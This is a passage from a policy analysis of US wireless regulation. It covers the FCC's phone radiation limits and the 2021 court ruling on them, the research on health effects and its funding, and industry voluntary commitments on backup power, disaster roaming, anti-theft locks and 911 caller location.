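According to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021), the limits protect against heating but not against "non-thermal" effects, meaning biological changes that radio waves might cause without heating tissue. Scientists dispute whether such effects occur at low levels and whether they are harmful. If they are, a limit based only on heating could be too high.

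The testing method also affects how much protection the limit gives. A laboratory tests the phone against a mannequin's head, then with a gap of up to 2.5 centimetres from its body. Many people carry a phone in a pocket, with almost no gap. Absorption falls quickly with distance, so a phone could pass the test and still exceed the limit in a pocket.

The FCC replied to this objection in 2019 that its limits include a large safety margin, so a phone that exceeded them in normal use would still be well below dangerous levels. That is reasonable if the margin is as large as the FCC believes, but the agency was defending its test by assuming that its limit was right. The FCC accepted this connection, saying that a challenge to its testing was "no different than a challenge to" the limits themselves. The connection also bears on whether federal law preempts city warning laws and lawsuits over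 radiation.

### Where the numbers came from

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress gave the FCC 180 days to put into force rules on the environmental effects of radio emissions. That was enough time to choose among existing standards but not to do new health research. The limits the agency adopted that year drew on standards from a committee of the American National Standards Institute, from IEEE and from the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. The council had also recommended the X-ray limit for televisions, and IEEE later wrote the phone battery standard.

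An engineering organization is well qualified for part of this work, because engineers who design radios know how to measure the radiation the human body absorbs, and a limit is useless if laboratories can't measure absorption consistently. But radio engineers have no special advantage in judging how much absorption is safe, which is a question for biologists and doctors.

The FCC set the limit but lacked medical expertise. The agencies with that expertise were the Environmental Protection Agency, which had held the lead role on the health effects of radio waves since 1970, and the FDA, which ran the radiation programme that had dealt with X-rays from televisions. The FCC could point out that the health agencies had not asked for a change, and the health agencies could regard the limit as the FCC's job.

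Federal appeals courts twice accepted the FCC's reliance on other agencies to assess the science. In 2000 the Second Circuit held that the FCC could expect the Environmental Protection Agency to keep track of the research, and in 2004 the D.C. Circuit let the FCC decline to reopen the limits at a time when other agencies saw no strong case for doing so.

### The inquiry that changed nothing

In March 2013 the FCC opened its own inquiry into whether the limits were still adequate. Wireless devices had become far more common since 1996, and IEEE had published a major revision of its standard in 2006. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body that recommends exposure limits, had issued guidelines that differed somewhat from the American ones. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic.

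The FCC asked whether to change the limits, particularly with children in mind, or its methods for checking compliance. It also asked about giving consumers better information and about extra precautions for equipment that already met the limits. The answers could have led to looser rules as well as stricter ones, because ICNIRP recommended a limit of 2 watts per kilogram for phones, higher than the FCC's 1.6.

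Over the next six and a half years the record grew to more than 10,500 pages. In late 2019 the FCC closed the inquiry, saying it found "no appropriate basis" for amending the limits. It made none of the other changes either. Its main reason was that the FDA saw no need for change.

### What the court found unexplained

Environmental Health Trust, a group that campaigns against wireless radiation, sued along with Children's Health Defense and others. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later the US health secretary, was one of the lawyers on their brief. In August 2021 the D.C. Circuit ruled partly in their favor, two to one.

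The FCC had cited three FDA statements. One was a web page saying the weight of scientific evidence had not linked phones with any health problems. Another, from 2018, said the evidence as a whole did not support a finding of harm to people at or below the limits. The third, a 2019 letter, discussed cancer in rats but no other illnesses.

Judge Robert Wilkins wrote that these statements gave conclusions without reasons. The challengers had submitted studies suggesting effects on memory, movement and reproduction at exposures below the limits, and the FDA's statements did not explain why it found them unconvincing. The court had rejected a similar answer before, when a Secretary of Agriculture used two sentences to explain why he would not tighten rules against deliberately injuring show horses. The FCC also argued that no health agency had expressed concern, but the court replied that the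 agencies' silence did not show whether they had looked at the evidence.

This gap undermined most of the FCC's other conclusions, which relied on the assumption that exposure below the limits was harmless. The agency had used that assumption to justify the space between phone and body in its tests, to set aside questions about long-term exposure and newer technology, and to dismiss the American Academy of Pediatrics' request for limits that took account of children and pregnant women. The court also faulted the FCC for ignoring an Interior Department letter about how communication towers affect migratory birds.

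The court accepted the FCC's response to the evidence on cancer. The FCC had argued that a large rat study by the government's National Toxicology Program did not apply to people because the rats received radiation over their whole bodies, at higher levels and for longer than people do, and because the study used signals from older 2G and 3G phones. It had also cited ICNIRP's detailed critique of the animal studies. The court still criticised the agency for never mentioning the international cancer classification on which it had asked for comments, and said it took no position on the scientific debate.

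In a partial dissent, Judge Karen Henderson examined five of the studies that the majority had cited and found them too tentative to matter. One, a summary, listed 31 studies that found no significant effect on human behaviour and 20 that did, at least four of which found improvements. Another counted biological effects in 93 of 100 studies but discussed exposure in relation to ICNIRP's limit, which is higher than the FCC's, so it was unclear how many had tested levels that the FCC allows. She dismissed a third, the BioInitiative Report, as a biased, self-published review.

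The dissenting judge's reading of the studies is fairly persuasive. The majority replied that a similar discussion by the FCC would probably have been enough, if those studies fairly represented the credible evidence. So the agency may have lost because it didn't write a few pages of analysis in an inquiry that took more than six years.

### Who pays for the research

Studies of phones and cancer are expensive, because researchers have to find many people with rare tumours and reconstruct how much they used a phone. Companies have the money and a direct interest in the answer. One way to handle this conflict of interest is to pass the money through an independent organisation.

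Interphone, an international study of phone use and tumours, received industry money through an intermediary. *Diagnostic radiological examinations and risk of intracranial tumours in adults*, one of the study's papers, lists the European Union and the International Union against Cancer as funders. The cancer union's contribution came from two industry bodies, the Mobile Manufacturers' Forum and the GSM Association, which represents mobile operators. Published agreements guaranteed the researchers complete scientific independence. The Canadian Wireless Telecommunications Association partly funded some of the Canadian work, under a government programme with similar protections.

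This arrangement is better than the one for testing phones, in which the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. An association that gives money to a cancer union can't quietly switch to a more agreeable researcher halfway through. But such a contract protects only existing studies, so an industry can still influence which questions scientists study and can stop paying when a project ends.

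Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, examined whether funding affects the results of controlled experiments that expose people to low-level radio waves. They searched three databases in February 2005 for experiments that measured outcomes such as brain activity, heart function, hormone levels and symptoms. For each experiment, they recorded the funder, the design and the quality of the methods. Their main measure was whether the experiment reported at least one statistically significant result.

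That measure is simple, but a study that tests more outcomes is more likely to find a significant effect by chance. An experiment that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if radio waves do nothing (1 − 0.95^20). If industry paid for narrower experiments than public funders did, its studies would look more reassuring even if nobody distorted a result. A significant effect is also not necessarily harmful.

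*A scoping review and evidence map of radiofrequency field exposure and genotoxicity*, published in 2025, grouped studies of damage to genetic material by funder. It reports that funding, the authors' field and the journal strongly influenced outcomes, and that earlier reviews had also found that funding mattered. It also classes telecom regulators as having a vested interest, and counts the studies they paid for separately from other government research.

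These comparisons can show that results vary with the funder, but not which group of studies is closer to the truth. Researchers who already believe phones are dangerous may also design and report their work in ways that favour their view. According to *Epidemiological criteria for causation applied to human health harms from RF-EMF exposure*, conflicts of interest have become perhaps the most contested issue in the field, and several researchers allege that many colleagues fail to declare money from telecommunications companies.

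Declaring a grant helps readers judge a study, but it doesn't correct a poor method. Pappas writes in Scientific American's *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that low-quality studies have plagued the field. Public money for well-designed experiments would reduce the need for industry funding and produce results that are easier to trust. In April 2026 the National Institutes of Health listed low-intensity electromagnetic radiation among the topics on which it would like proposals, but its notice, *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026), did not itself offer funding.

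### Is the limit unsafe?

The broadest recent evidence comes from twelve systematic reviews that the World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned. More than 80 scientists worked on them, and the journal Environment International published them between 2023 and 2025. BERENIS, a Swiss government advisory group on radiation, assessed all twelve in *Assessment of WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of RF-EMF* (2025).

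The human evidence is mostly reassuring. One of the reviews covered 63 papers, published between 1994 and 2022, on the most-studied tumours. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* reports that the review found no link between mobile phones and tumours of the brain, its lining, the hearing nerve, the pituitary gland or the salivary glands. Risk also did not rise with years since first use or total call time. BERENIS has moderate confidence that there is no effect on tumours of the brain and head.

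Experiments on volunteers found, with moderate or high confidence, no effect on symptoms such as headaches or on most measures of thinking. Studies of everyday exposure showed no harm for most other outcomes, including fertility, but they were too few or too weak to give much confidence.

The animal evidence is more troubling. The review of laboratory animals found, with moderate or high confidence, more tumours of the heart's nerve tissue and of the brain after exposure. These findings come largely from two big experiments, one by the National Toxicology Program and one by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy. Other animal studies suggested, with moderate confidence, that exposed males were less likely to reproduce and exposed females had lighter offspring.

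The reasons the FCC gave in 2019 for discounting the rat study still apply. *Cellphone health risks are focus of new government study* (DiMella, 2026) reports that John Bucher, a senior scientist on the rat study, made the same point about whole-body exposure and higher doses. Toxicologists often use high doses so that a rare effect will show up in a few hundred animals. Such results don't reveal the risk at ordinary levels, but they are a good reason to repeat the experiment. Teams in Japan and elsewhere began doing that in 2019, and by 2025 their work was in its "final stages", according to Microwave News (2025).

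Critics think the WHO reviews were too reassuring. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that they give no assurance of safety. *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* objects that the review of oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, excluded about 99.5% of the relevant research. It cites a bibliography by the researcher Henry Lai in which 89% of 367 papers reported significant effects.

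A count like Lai's is weak evidence, because journals are more likely to publish positive findings and because a poor experiment counts as much as a good one. But a review that leaves out nearly all the literature can't settle the question either, and this one rated most of the evidence it did include as low or very low in quality.

Meike Mevissen, the Swiss toxicologist who led the review of animal cancer studies, said her team had to defend itself against interference from the WHO. "They tried to tell us how to do our work," she told a Swiss news site, according to Microwave News (2026). This is one participant's account, and any pressure did not stop her team from publishing a conclusion that many health agencies did not share.

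BERENIS concluded that the evidence was too limited and ambivalent for firm conclusions about human health, but saw hardly any sign of substantial harm to healthy people. Australia's radiation regulator, ARPANSA, was more confident in its summary, titled *WHO-commissioned Systematic Reviews Show No Health Risks from Everyday RF EMF Exposure*. CTIA's spokesperson told DiMella that research had not shown radio energy from phones and wireless equipment to cause health problems. That statement is a fair summary of the human studies, but it leaves out the animal findings.

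Phones that meet the limit are therefore probably not causing large harms, and there is now reasonably good evidence that they don't cause brain tumours. They could still cause a small increase in some less-studied illness.

### Could the process have found out?

A limit can turn out to be safe even if the process that set it would have missed a danger. If 5 in 100,000 people developed a certain type of tumour each year and phones raised that rate by a tenth, there would be one extra case a year for every 200,000 users. No doctor or phone company would notice, but in a country with 300 million users it would mean 1,500 extra cases a year. Only large studies could detect so small an effect, and they could change the limit only if someone with the power to do so read them.

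The WHO organised such a review of the research, but slowly. In 1995 it set out the aims of its electromagnetic fields project, on a five-year timetable. According to an email by Gledhill, a New Zealand radiation consultant (*Chat with Emilie van Deventer*, 2026), the official in charge hoped in January 2026 to publish the main report on radio waves before September. The report is meant to update one from 1993.

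In August 2021, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to justify its phone radiation limits, but left them in force and set no deadline. Leaving them in force was sensible, because striking them down would have left phones with no limits. But with the limits in place and no deadline, the FCC faced no consequences for delay. *Feds Pressed On RFK Jr.'s Call To Study Cell Emission Risks* (Dreid, 2026) reported that in April 2026 Environmental Health Trust was still asking the FCC to comply.

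On 17 September 2026, more than five years after the ruling, the FCC asked for comments on the court's questions. It said it would give particular weight to comments from people with expertise in health and safety, according to *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026), a notice from ARRL, the national association for amateur radio. The comment period closed on 22 October, and the FCC has not changed the limits.

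The health department has become more active than it was in 2013. In January 2026 it announced a study of phone radiation, and the FDA removed web pages containing what a department spokesman, speaking to DiMella, called "old conclusions". The court had criticised the FCC for relying on unexplained FDA conclusions, and withdrawing conclusions without publishing a new assessment leaves the public no better informed.

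On the same day as the FCC's notice, HHS (2026), the health department, asked experts and the public for evidence on electromagnetic fields. Its questions go well beyond the court's order. According to J News Network's *Federal comment period on electromagnetic fields, wireless radiation exposure closes Oct. 21* (2026), the department asks about exposure from several devices at once, antennas near homes and schools, and whether tests reflect the way people use their phones. It also asks whether federal agencies should do more to track illnesses possibly related to exposure. Better tracking would help with the problem of rare tumours if researchers could also find out how much each patient had used a phone.

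The department has also invited people to describe symptoms they attribute to wireless devices. Such accounts can suggest what to study, but they can't show that radio waves caused the symptoms. The experiments on volunteers are a much better guide because they compare symptoms with and without exposure.

Kennedy, who helped bring the lawsuit against the FCC, now oversees the department's review of the evidence, and he said in January that he was "very concerned" about electromagnetic radiation. Scientists who doubt that phones are harmful may therefore distrust the department's findings, just as campaigners distrust industry-funded research. The department could reduce that distrust by publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting each major study, which is also what the court wanted from the FCC.

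## Voluntary commitments offered while a rule was pending

When officials propose a rule, a trade association often responds with a voluntary commitment, a public pledge that its members will do some of what the rule would require. Usually, a harm gets attention, such as a hurricane that cuts off mobile phones, and an agency or legislature proposes a rule. The association then announces its pledge, and the officials either drop the rule or pass it anyway. On phone radiation, the FCC has spent years asking questions without proposing a stricter limit, so the industry has had little to bargain over.

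A pledge can take effect within weeks, doesn't draw lawsuits, and can be designed around companies' existing equipment. But officials must judge it before anyone knows whether the companies will keep it. They can compare it with what the rule would have required and with what the companies were already doing. A pledge that requires much less than the rule and little more than existing practice mainly serves to stop the rule.

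### Backup power after Hurricane Katrina

The wireless industry defeated the first backup power rule it faced without offering a voluntary commitment. A cell site, the antennas and radio equipment that serve one area, normally runs on grid power. Hurricane Katrina cut power along the Gulf Coast in 2005, and in 2007 the FCC ordered mobile carriers to keep at least eight hours of emergency power at their cell sites. A carrier could claim an exemption where a law, a safety risk or a private agreement prevented it from complying. For any other site that fell short, it had to show another way to provide backup power to the whole area the site served.

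CTIA and Sprint Nextel sued, arguing that the FCC had no authority to make the rule, had given too little notice and had acted arbitrarily. In *CTIA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit did not decide any of these points, because the rule could not take effect until the Office of Management and Budget approved its information-collection requirements.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before they collect information from the public. The backup power rule required carriers to report which sites complied, which were exempt and which were neither. Only these reports needed approval, but the FCC had ordered that the whole rule, including the battery requirement, would take effect once the budget office approved them. The court suspended the rule in February 2008 while it considered the case. The budget office told FCC staff informally that it would prefer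 not to start its review during the suspension, so the FCC didn't submit the reports. In July the judges held that the case was unripe, meaning too early to decide, because the rule might never take effect.

Judge Judith Rogers agreed that the case was unripe but called the FCC's decision to wait "misguided". She pointed out that the agency itself had said lives could depend on backup power.

The budget office later rejected the reports. According to the Benton Institute's *Regulators hang up on cell tower backup rules*, the office found that the FCC had not sought public comment on them, shown that they would be useful, or shown that it had the staff to read them. The industry had predicted that the reports would run to hundreds of thousands of pages. The FCC could have overridden the budget office by a vote, but the rule never took effect.

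CTIA's side therefore won without any court deciding whether the rule was lawful. The budget office had a point about reports that nobody would read, but the FCC could have shortened the forms and kept the battery requirement. The FCC's mistake was making the safety requirement depend on approval of the forms.

Eight hours of backup power would have helped less than one might expect. GAO's *FCC Should Improve Monitoring of Industry Efforts to Strengthen Wireless Network Resiliency* (2017) analysed 6,002 wireless outages that began with accidents, disasters or vandalism between 2009 and 2016. Carriers gave power failure as the direct cause of only 465, or 8%. Nearly all of those 465 happened in natural disasters, which caused about a quarter of the 6,002 outages, so power failure accounts for roughly three in ten disaster outages (465 of about 1,500). The median disaster outage lasted between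 19 and 36 hours, depending on the year, so an eight-hour battery would have delayed many of these outages without preventing them. Even so, people often need to call for help in those first hours.

Batteries would also not have helped in the 87% of outages caused by faults in another company's network, usually a cable cut by someone digging.

### The 2016 framework

After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, the FCC tried a milder approach. In 2013 it proposed requiring each carrier to publicly report, every day during major emergencies, what percentage of its cell sites were working. The rule would not have required backup batteries. The FCC hoped that customers would compare carriers and that carriers would strengthen their networks to avoid looking bad.

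CTIA argued that the figures would mislead people, because a phone can often connect through a neighbouring site when the nearest one fails. It also said that carriers would put reporting ahead of repairs and might avoid installing small cells, the low-power sites that fill coverage gaps, if the measure made them look worse. Vermont's utility regulator replied that the percentage would still be "more valuable than having no information at all". Consumers Union and AARP, which represents older Americans, wanted the FCC to set performance standards as well, because they doubted that disclosure alone would achieve much.

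On 27 April 2016 CTIA and five carriers (AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile, U.S. Cellular and Verizon) filed the Wireless Network Resiliency Cooperative Framework. They promised to let rivals' customers roam on their networks in a disaster and to share equipment. They also promised to plan with local officials, help customers prepare and support publishing outage figures.

The last promise resembled the proposed rule but removed its main feature, separate figures for each carrier. The framework instead supported county figures for all carriers combined. If two carriers each had 50 sites in a county, and one lost 40 while the other lost 4, the proposed rule would have shown losses of 80% and 8%. The framework would show a single figure of 44%, which is of some use to emergency managers but gives neither carrier's customers a reason to switch.

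The promises also applied only when federal emergency managers had activated a communications support team and the FCC had activated its disaster reporting system. Even then, a carrier had to allow roaming on its network only if it judged that this was technically feasible and would not harm its own customers. When floods in August 2016 put 20 Louisiana parishes in a federal disaster area, the emergency managers did not activate the team. Several carriers told FCC staff that they had honoured the arrangements anyway.

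New York City asked for a lower threshold that would include state and local emergencies. Two associations of rural carriers objected that national carriers often didn't test whether their own customers could use a rural network. Roaming works only if both companies have tested it, so in a disaster those customers might have no service in an area where a rural carrier's sites were still running.

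The FCC accepted the framework in December 2016, dropped the disclosure rule and closed the proceeding. Its order, *Improving the Resiliency of Mobile Wireless Communications Networks* (2016), described the framework as a more cost-effective way to reach the same goals. The FCC acknowledged the objections about roaming and thresholds but changed nothing in response.

A year later GAO found that the FCC could not tell whether the framework worked. The agency did not decide until August 2017 which of its divisions would monitor the framework. Its monitoring plan tracked whether the companies had completed initial tasks, such as publishing best practices, but not results, such as how many roaming requests carriers made and granted. Neither the FCC nor the industry had set measures of success. Only two more carriers had joined by October 2017, and an emergency manager in a state hit by Hurricane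 Matthew did not know the framework existed.

Seven of the 24 companies, agencies and groups that GAO interviewed, including carriers, said the framework largely formalized what carriers already did. If they are right, the FCC gave up a new rule in return for existing practice. Still, two of the signatories used roaming arrangements during Hurricane Matthew in 2016, and four carriers opened their networks to one another in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, when most of the island's cell sites were out for months. Without comparable records of earlier disasters, nobody can say how much of this cooperation the framework caused.

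### California's blackouts and the 72-hour rule

In October 2019 the California utility PG&E deliberately cut power to large areas so that its lines would not start wildfires. At one point 874 cell sites were down. In Marin County, just north of San Francisco, about 57% of cell sites were out across all carriers. Because that figure combines the carriers, the public can't tell from it whether some had prepared better than others. The rule the FCC dropped would have given the public a separate percentage for each carrier every day.

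RCRC, which represents rural counties, reported that more than 19% of sites were out in each of five other counties, including Napa and Sonoma. It said the outages kept many residents from receiving emergency notifications and from reaching 911. The federal framework did not formally apply because emergency managers had not activated the communications support team.

California's regulator acted within nine months. In July 2020 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) required wireless carriers to have 72 hours of backup power in areas with a high fire threat, enough to maintain a minimum level of service and coverage. Carriers had 12 months to comply. The Associated Press (2020) reported that one commissioner noted that 88% of the state's 911 calls came from wireless devices. CTIA argued that federal law preempted the rule.

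The 72-hour figure has exceptions. According to Jenner & Block's *New Backup Power Mandates for California Communications Companies*, a carrier can exempt a site if it doesn't need backup power, if backup power would be unsafe there, or if installing it is "objectively impossible or infeasible". Exemptions are sensible, since some rooftops can't carry the weight of a generator. But the carrier knows the site and the regulator usually doesn't, so a false claim is hard to spot.

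The rule is still in force, and its terms are under dispute. A later state law lets the regulator accept less than 72 hours in some circumstances but doesn't require it to change the 2020 decision (FindLaw, *California Code, Public Utilities Code*). In July 2025 the regulator opened a proceeding to update its rules. The proceeding could cover changes to the 72-hour requirement, the use of mobile generators and enforcement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Communications Infrastructure Update* (2026).

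The evidence in that proceeding is mixed. Communications Daily's *Telecom Interests Challenge CPUC's Proposed Changes to Backup Power Rules* (2025) reports that a telephone workers' union and a consumer group told the regulator that networks had failed again in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. They wanted one mobile generator for every site without fixed backup power. The regulator asked how it could verify carriers' claims that some sites could not comply, and Verizon said it was unclear why the existing explanations were not enough. The failures could mean that carriers had not complied, that exempt sites mattered more than expected, or that fire destroyed the equipment, which batteries cannot prevent. Verizon (2026) was still filing comments in July 2026.

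### The framework becomes a rule

In 2021, after Hurricane Ida, winter storms in Texas and more wildfires, the FCC started again with a new proceeding. In June 2022 it made the framework mandatory for every company that runs its own mobile network, under the name Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative. The order, the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2022), also repaired several of the weaknesses that critics had pointed out six years earlier:

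- Carriers with overlapping coverage must sign roaming agreements with each other before a disaster and test them in both directions.
- Either of the two federal activations is enough to trigger the duties, and the FCC can also trigger them at a state's request.
- Carriers must report on how well they carried out their duties when the FCC asks for reports after a disaster.

CTIA and AT&T argued that a mandate would reduce carriers' flexibility, but CTIA was open to wider triggers, and nobody disputed the FCC's authority to require these steps from mobile carriers. Challenging that authority had been one of the main points of CTIA's 2007 lawsuit. The pledge probably explains the change, because companies that had praised the framework for years could hardly call it unworkable. Most of the rule's text also came from the pledge.

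The FCC estimated that set-up would cost the 63 regional and local carriers outside the framework about $945,000, or $15,000 each for 200 hours of work. CTIA and the Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller carriers, replied that 200 hours was far too low. They asked for at least 12 months for larger carriers and 18 for small ones, counted from the budget office's approval. In *Resilient Networks* (2023), the FCC moved the deadline from 2023 to 1 May 2024 for all carriers. It refused the longer extension because that would have left phone users without the new protections through the 2024 hurricane and wildfire seasons as well. It agreed to presume that roaming agreements are confidential, as the associations had asked.

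Mandatory roaming took effect eight years after the pledge and more than ten years after the FCC first proposed to act. The 2022 order postponed action on power outages, so 21 years after Katrina, no federal rule requires backup power at cell sites.

The FCC activated the new duties for Hurricane Helene in September 2024, at Florida's request. But the FCC presumes that carriers' reports are confidential, and as of December 2025 it had published nothing on how well the rule worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025), so the public knows little more about results than GAO did in 2017. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the FCC could abolish the rule in its current deregulation drive, because Congress has never put it into law.

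So far the FCC has only trimmed the reporting requirements. Daily outage reports in disasters were voluntary until February 2025, when they became compulsory for wireless carriers. In May 2026 the agency replaced ten worksheets with a single form, added a one-click option for days without changes and dropped the final report, according to the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026). Most of this seems harmless, and small carriers with a few engineers will benefit.

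The FCC removed a question about how much of a network's usual capacity was available, after CTIA said the agency could work this out from the number of sites in operation. CTIA had earlier called that number a poor measure of a network's reliability, when the FCC proposed publishing it for each carrier. Capacity and reliability are different, but if the site count is good enough for emergency managers, it is hard to see why it would be useless to customers.

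### Anti-theft locks

Thieves robbed people of their smartphones in the street because the phones were easy to resell. In 2013, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, began pressing manufacturers to add a "kill switch", a lock that makes a stolen phone useless to anyone but its owner.

CTIA opposed the kill switch at first, warning that hackers might use it to disable other people's phones. It preferred a shared database that let carriers refuse service to phones reported as stolen. The database did little about phones that thieves sold abroad, where carriers might not check it.

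Apple moved first, introducing Activation Lock in September 2013. The feature requires the owner's account password before anyone can erase an iPhone and set it up again. In April 2014 CTIA announced its pledge, in which the main manufacturers and carriers promised that smartphones made for sale in the United States after July 2015 would offer a free tool, preinstalled or downloadable, for remotely erasing and locking a lost phone.

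Minnesota and California passed laws the same year covering phones made from July 2015. Minnesota's law closely resembled the pledge and also accepted a downloadable tool. Schneiderman and Gascón had criticised the pledge for leaving owners to opt in. California went further by requiring phones to prompt owners to turn on the lock during set-up, so owners had to decline it rather than look for it. CTIA objected that the industry had already acted and that different state requirements would hold back innovation.

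The dispute over the default mattered because a thief usually can't tell whether a phone is locked. Suppose an unlocked phone sells for $400 and a locked one for $50 in parts. If 20% of owners use the lock, a stolen phone is worth $330 on average (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 50). If 90% use it, the average is $85. A lock that few people turn on therefore protects their data but hardly discourages robbery. When nearly everyone uses it, thieves have less reason to steal any phone, which also protects the people who turned the lock off.

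The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the California bill, worrying that it did not say clearly enough who could activate the lock and that police or criminals might use the lock to silence phones. The fear had some basis, since San Francisco's transit agency had shut off mobile service in some stations in 2011 to disrupt a protest. The group also argued that the law was unnecessary because owners could already get anti-theft tools, and that a mandate might discourage better ones. The final law addresses part of the objection by applying California's existing limits on government shutdowns of phone service to the lock, but the risk remains that someone will break into the system that sends the lock command.

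In February 2015 Schneiderman and Gascón reported that iPhone robberies had fallen by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco in the 12 months after Apple introduced its lock. Police figures from early 2014 showed thefts of Samsung phones rising while thefts of iPhones fell. This makes it more likely that the lock caused the drop, because a general fall in street crime should have affected both brands. It also suggests that some thieves switched to phones without a lock, in which case the fall in iPhone robberies overstates the benefit to the public.

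The pledge and the laws can't be directly credited, because the 12 months ended in September 2014, ten months before any of their deadlines. Apple may have acted partly because prosecutors were pressing it, and it also had a commercial reason to sell a phone that thieves avoided. The laws could have helped later by extending locks to other brands, which was worth doing given thieves' switch to Samsung phones, but the 2015 figures can't be used to measure that effect.

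### What made a pledge bind

The anti-theft pledge was the stronger of CTIA's two commitments, partly because it had a deadline that outsiders could check. After July 2015, anyone could buy a new phone and see whether it came with a lock. The resiliency framework set a deadline of 1 June 2016 for meeting local officials but none for signing or testing roaming agreements, so a carrier that had made no roaming arrangements would not have broken its commitment until a hurricane hit.

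Who signs a voluntary commitment matters as much as its wording. Apple, Samsung and Google joined the anti-theft pledge, so it covered most of the phones on sale. The framework's five carriers served most of the country, but both carriers have to agree to roaming, and the rural carriers most likely to need a national carrier's help had mostly not joined. Even in 2022, the framework had only six carriers.

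The effects of phone locks were measured better than outages because the police were already counting robberies and CTIA had no control over the figures. The carriers held the outage data, and the framework kept it combined across companies. The FCC gave up figures for each company in exchange for the pledge. An agency that accepts a pledge could instead insist on a few such figures before dropping a rule.

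The framework was also, in effect, off by default. It applied only after two federal agencies had acted, just as a downloadable lock protects people only after they install it. Both defaults suited the companies, which could truthfully say that the protection was available. California's lock law and the FCC's 2022 rule each changed the default, and neither change required much new technology.

A continuing threat of regulation is probably the most important condition, although two cases can't prove it. CTIA announced the anti-theft pledge while state legislators were working on bills, and they kept working on them afterward. Companies that missed the July 2015 deadline would have broken the law as well as the pledge. The FCC, by contrast, closed its proceeding eight months after receiving the framework, before anyone had conducted a post-hurricane review. When the agency later wanted a rule,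 it had to open a new proceeding, so carriers did not face a rule until five and a half years after the first proceeding closed.

The FCC could easily have kept the old proceeding open by suspending the disclosure rule for two hurricane seasons and saying which results would lead it to drop the rule for good. Carriers that meant to keep their promises would have lost nothing, and the rest would have had a reason to test their roaming agreements. Buyers can apply similar pressure without a regulator, as mobile carriers did when they refused phones without a battery certificate. Emergency coverage had no such buyers, because customers choosing a phone plan couldn't see which networks had failed in the last storm.

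## Agreements negotiated with emergency services and disabled users

CTIA made its storm and anti-theft pledges without needing anyone outside the industry to agree to them. For locating mobile 911 callers and making phones work with hearing aids, trade associations first negotiated deals with groups the rules were meant to help, and the FCC then based its rules on those deals. A deal should be stronger than a pledge because an outside group has to accept the terms. The hearing-aid deal led to stricter rules, largely on schedule. The 911 agreements also set rising targets, but the industry abandoned one of the most important promises in them and missed a deadline on another.

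### The 1996 agreement on finding callers

A 911 call centre can usually look up the address of a landline. In 1994 mobile users made almost 18 million calls to 911 and similar numbers, but the centres had no such record for mobile phones. The FCC proposed that, after five years, carriers should be able to locate a caller within 125 metres in three dimensions. Public safety groups supported a compulsory timetable, while carriers generally opposed any fixed schedule.

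In February 1996, after the comment period had closed, CTIA filed a joint proposal with APCO, NENA and NASNA, three associations that represent emergency call centres and state 911 officials. According to the FCC's *Revision of the Commission's Rules To Ensure Compatibility with Enhanced 911* (1996), CTIA now accepted a five-year deadline. In the proposal, the four associations dropped the height requirement and asked for a way to fund both carriers' and call centres' costs.

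Dropping height made little difference at the time, since a vertical error of 125 metres is about 40 storeys. But it left height out of the FCC's accuracy rules until 2015.

The FCC adopted most of the deal that June. Carriers had 18 months to start reporting which cell site had received a call, and five years to become able to locate callers within 125 metres in 67% of cases. These duties applied only where a call centre had requested the data and could use it, and a way to cover the costs was in place.

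The Ad Hoc Alliance for Public Access to 911, a campaign group that had not signed the deal, objected that the agreement would block emergency calls from some people travelling outside their own carrier's area. The Alliance also thought the public safety groups had been misled. The FCC largely fixed the problem of blocked calls by requiring carriers to pass on 911 calls from any phone that transmits an identification code, without first checking whether the caller is a customer. Asking for public comment on the deal therefore helped people the negotiators had overlooked.

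The FCC then revised the accuracy rules several times. The FCC (1999) set the targets at 100 metres for 67% of calls and 300 metres for 95% when the network located the phone, and at 50 and 150 metres when the phone located itself. The FCC (2000) gave carriers seven more months to begin selling phones with location technology. In 2007, about six years after the original deadline, it was still setting annual steps, now requiring carriers to meet the targets within each call centre's area by September 2012.

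Carriers sued, and the D.C. Circuit suspended the 2007 rule in March 2008. That July, APCO and NENA told the FCC they would accept measurement by county instead (FCC, 2010). Averaging over a larger area lets a carrier offset poor results in one town with good results in another. The 95% targets had also become 90% by the time the FCC (2011) restated them.

### The 2014 roadmap

By 2014 people made most wireless calls indoors, where satellite signals are weak, but the FCC's rules required tests of location accuracy only outdoors. In February the agency proposed indoor standards, including one for the caller's vertical location, and invited industry and public safety groups to suggest an alternative. In November AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon filed an alternative called the Roadmap jointly with two public safety groups, APCO and NENA. CTIA, the wireless trade association, did not sign,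 but APCO called the association "integral to facilitating the discussions".

The FCC (2014) asked the public whether the Roadmap was a reasonable alternative to its own proposal. VoLTE calls are voice calls carried over a 4G data network.

| | FCC proposal, February 2014 | Roadmap, November 2014 | Final rule, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that count | Indoor only | Indoor and outdoor | Indoor and outdoor |
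| Within 2 years | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| Within 3 years | No target | 50% | 50% |
| Within 5 years | 80% | 75% of VoLTE calls | 70% |
| Within 6 years | No target | 80% of VoLTE calls | 80% |
| Height | Within 3 metres for 67% of indoor calls in 3 years and 80% in 5 | No figure | Carriers propose a figure in 3 years and meet it in the 25 largest markets in 6 |

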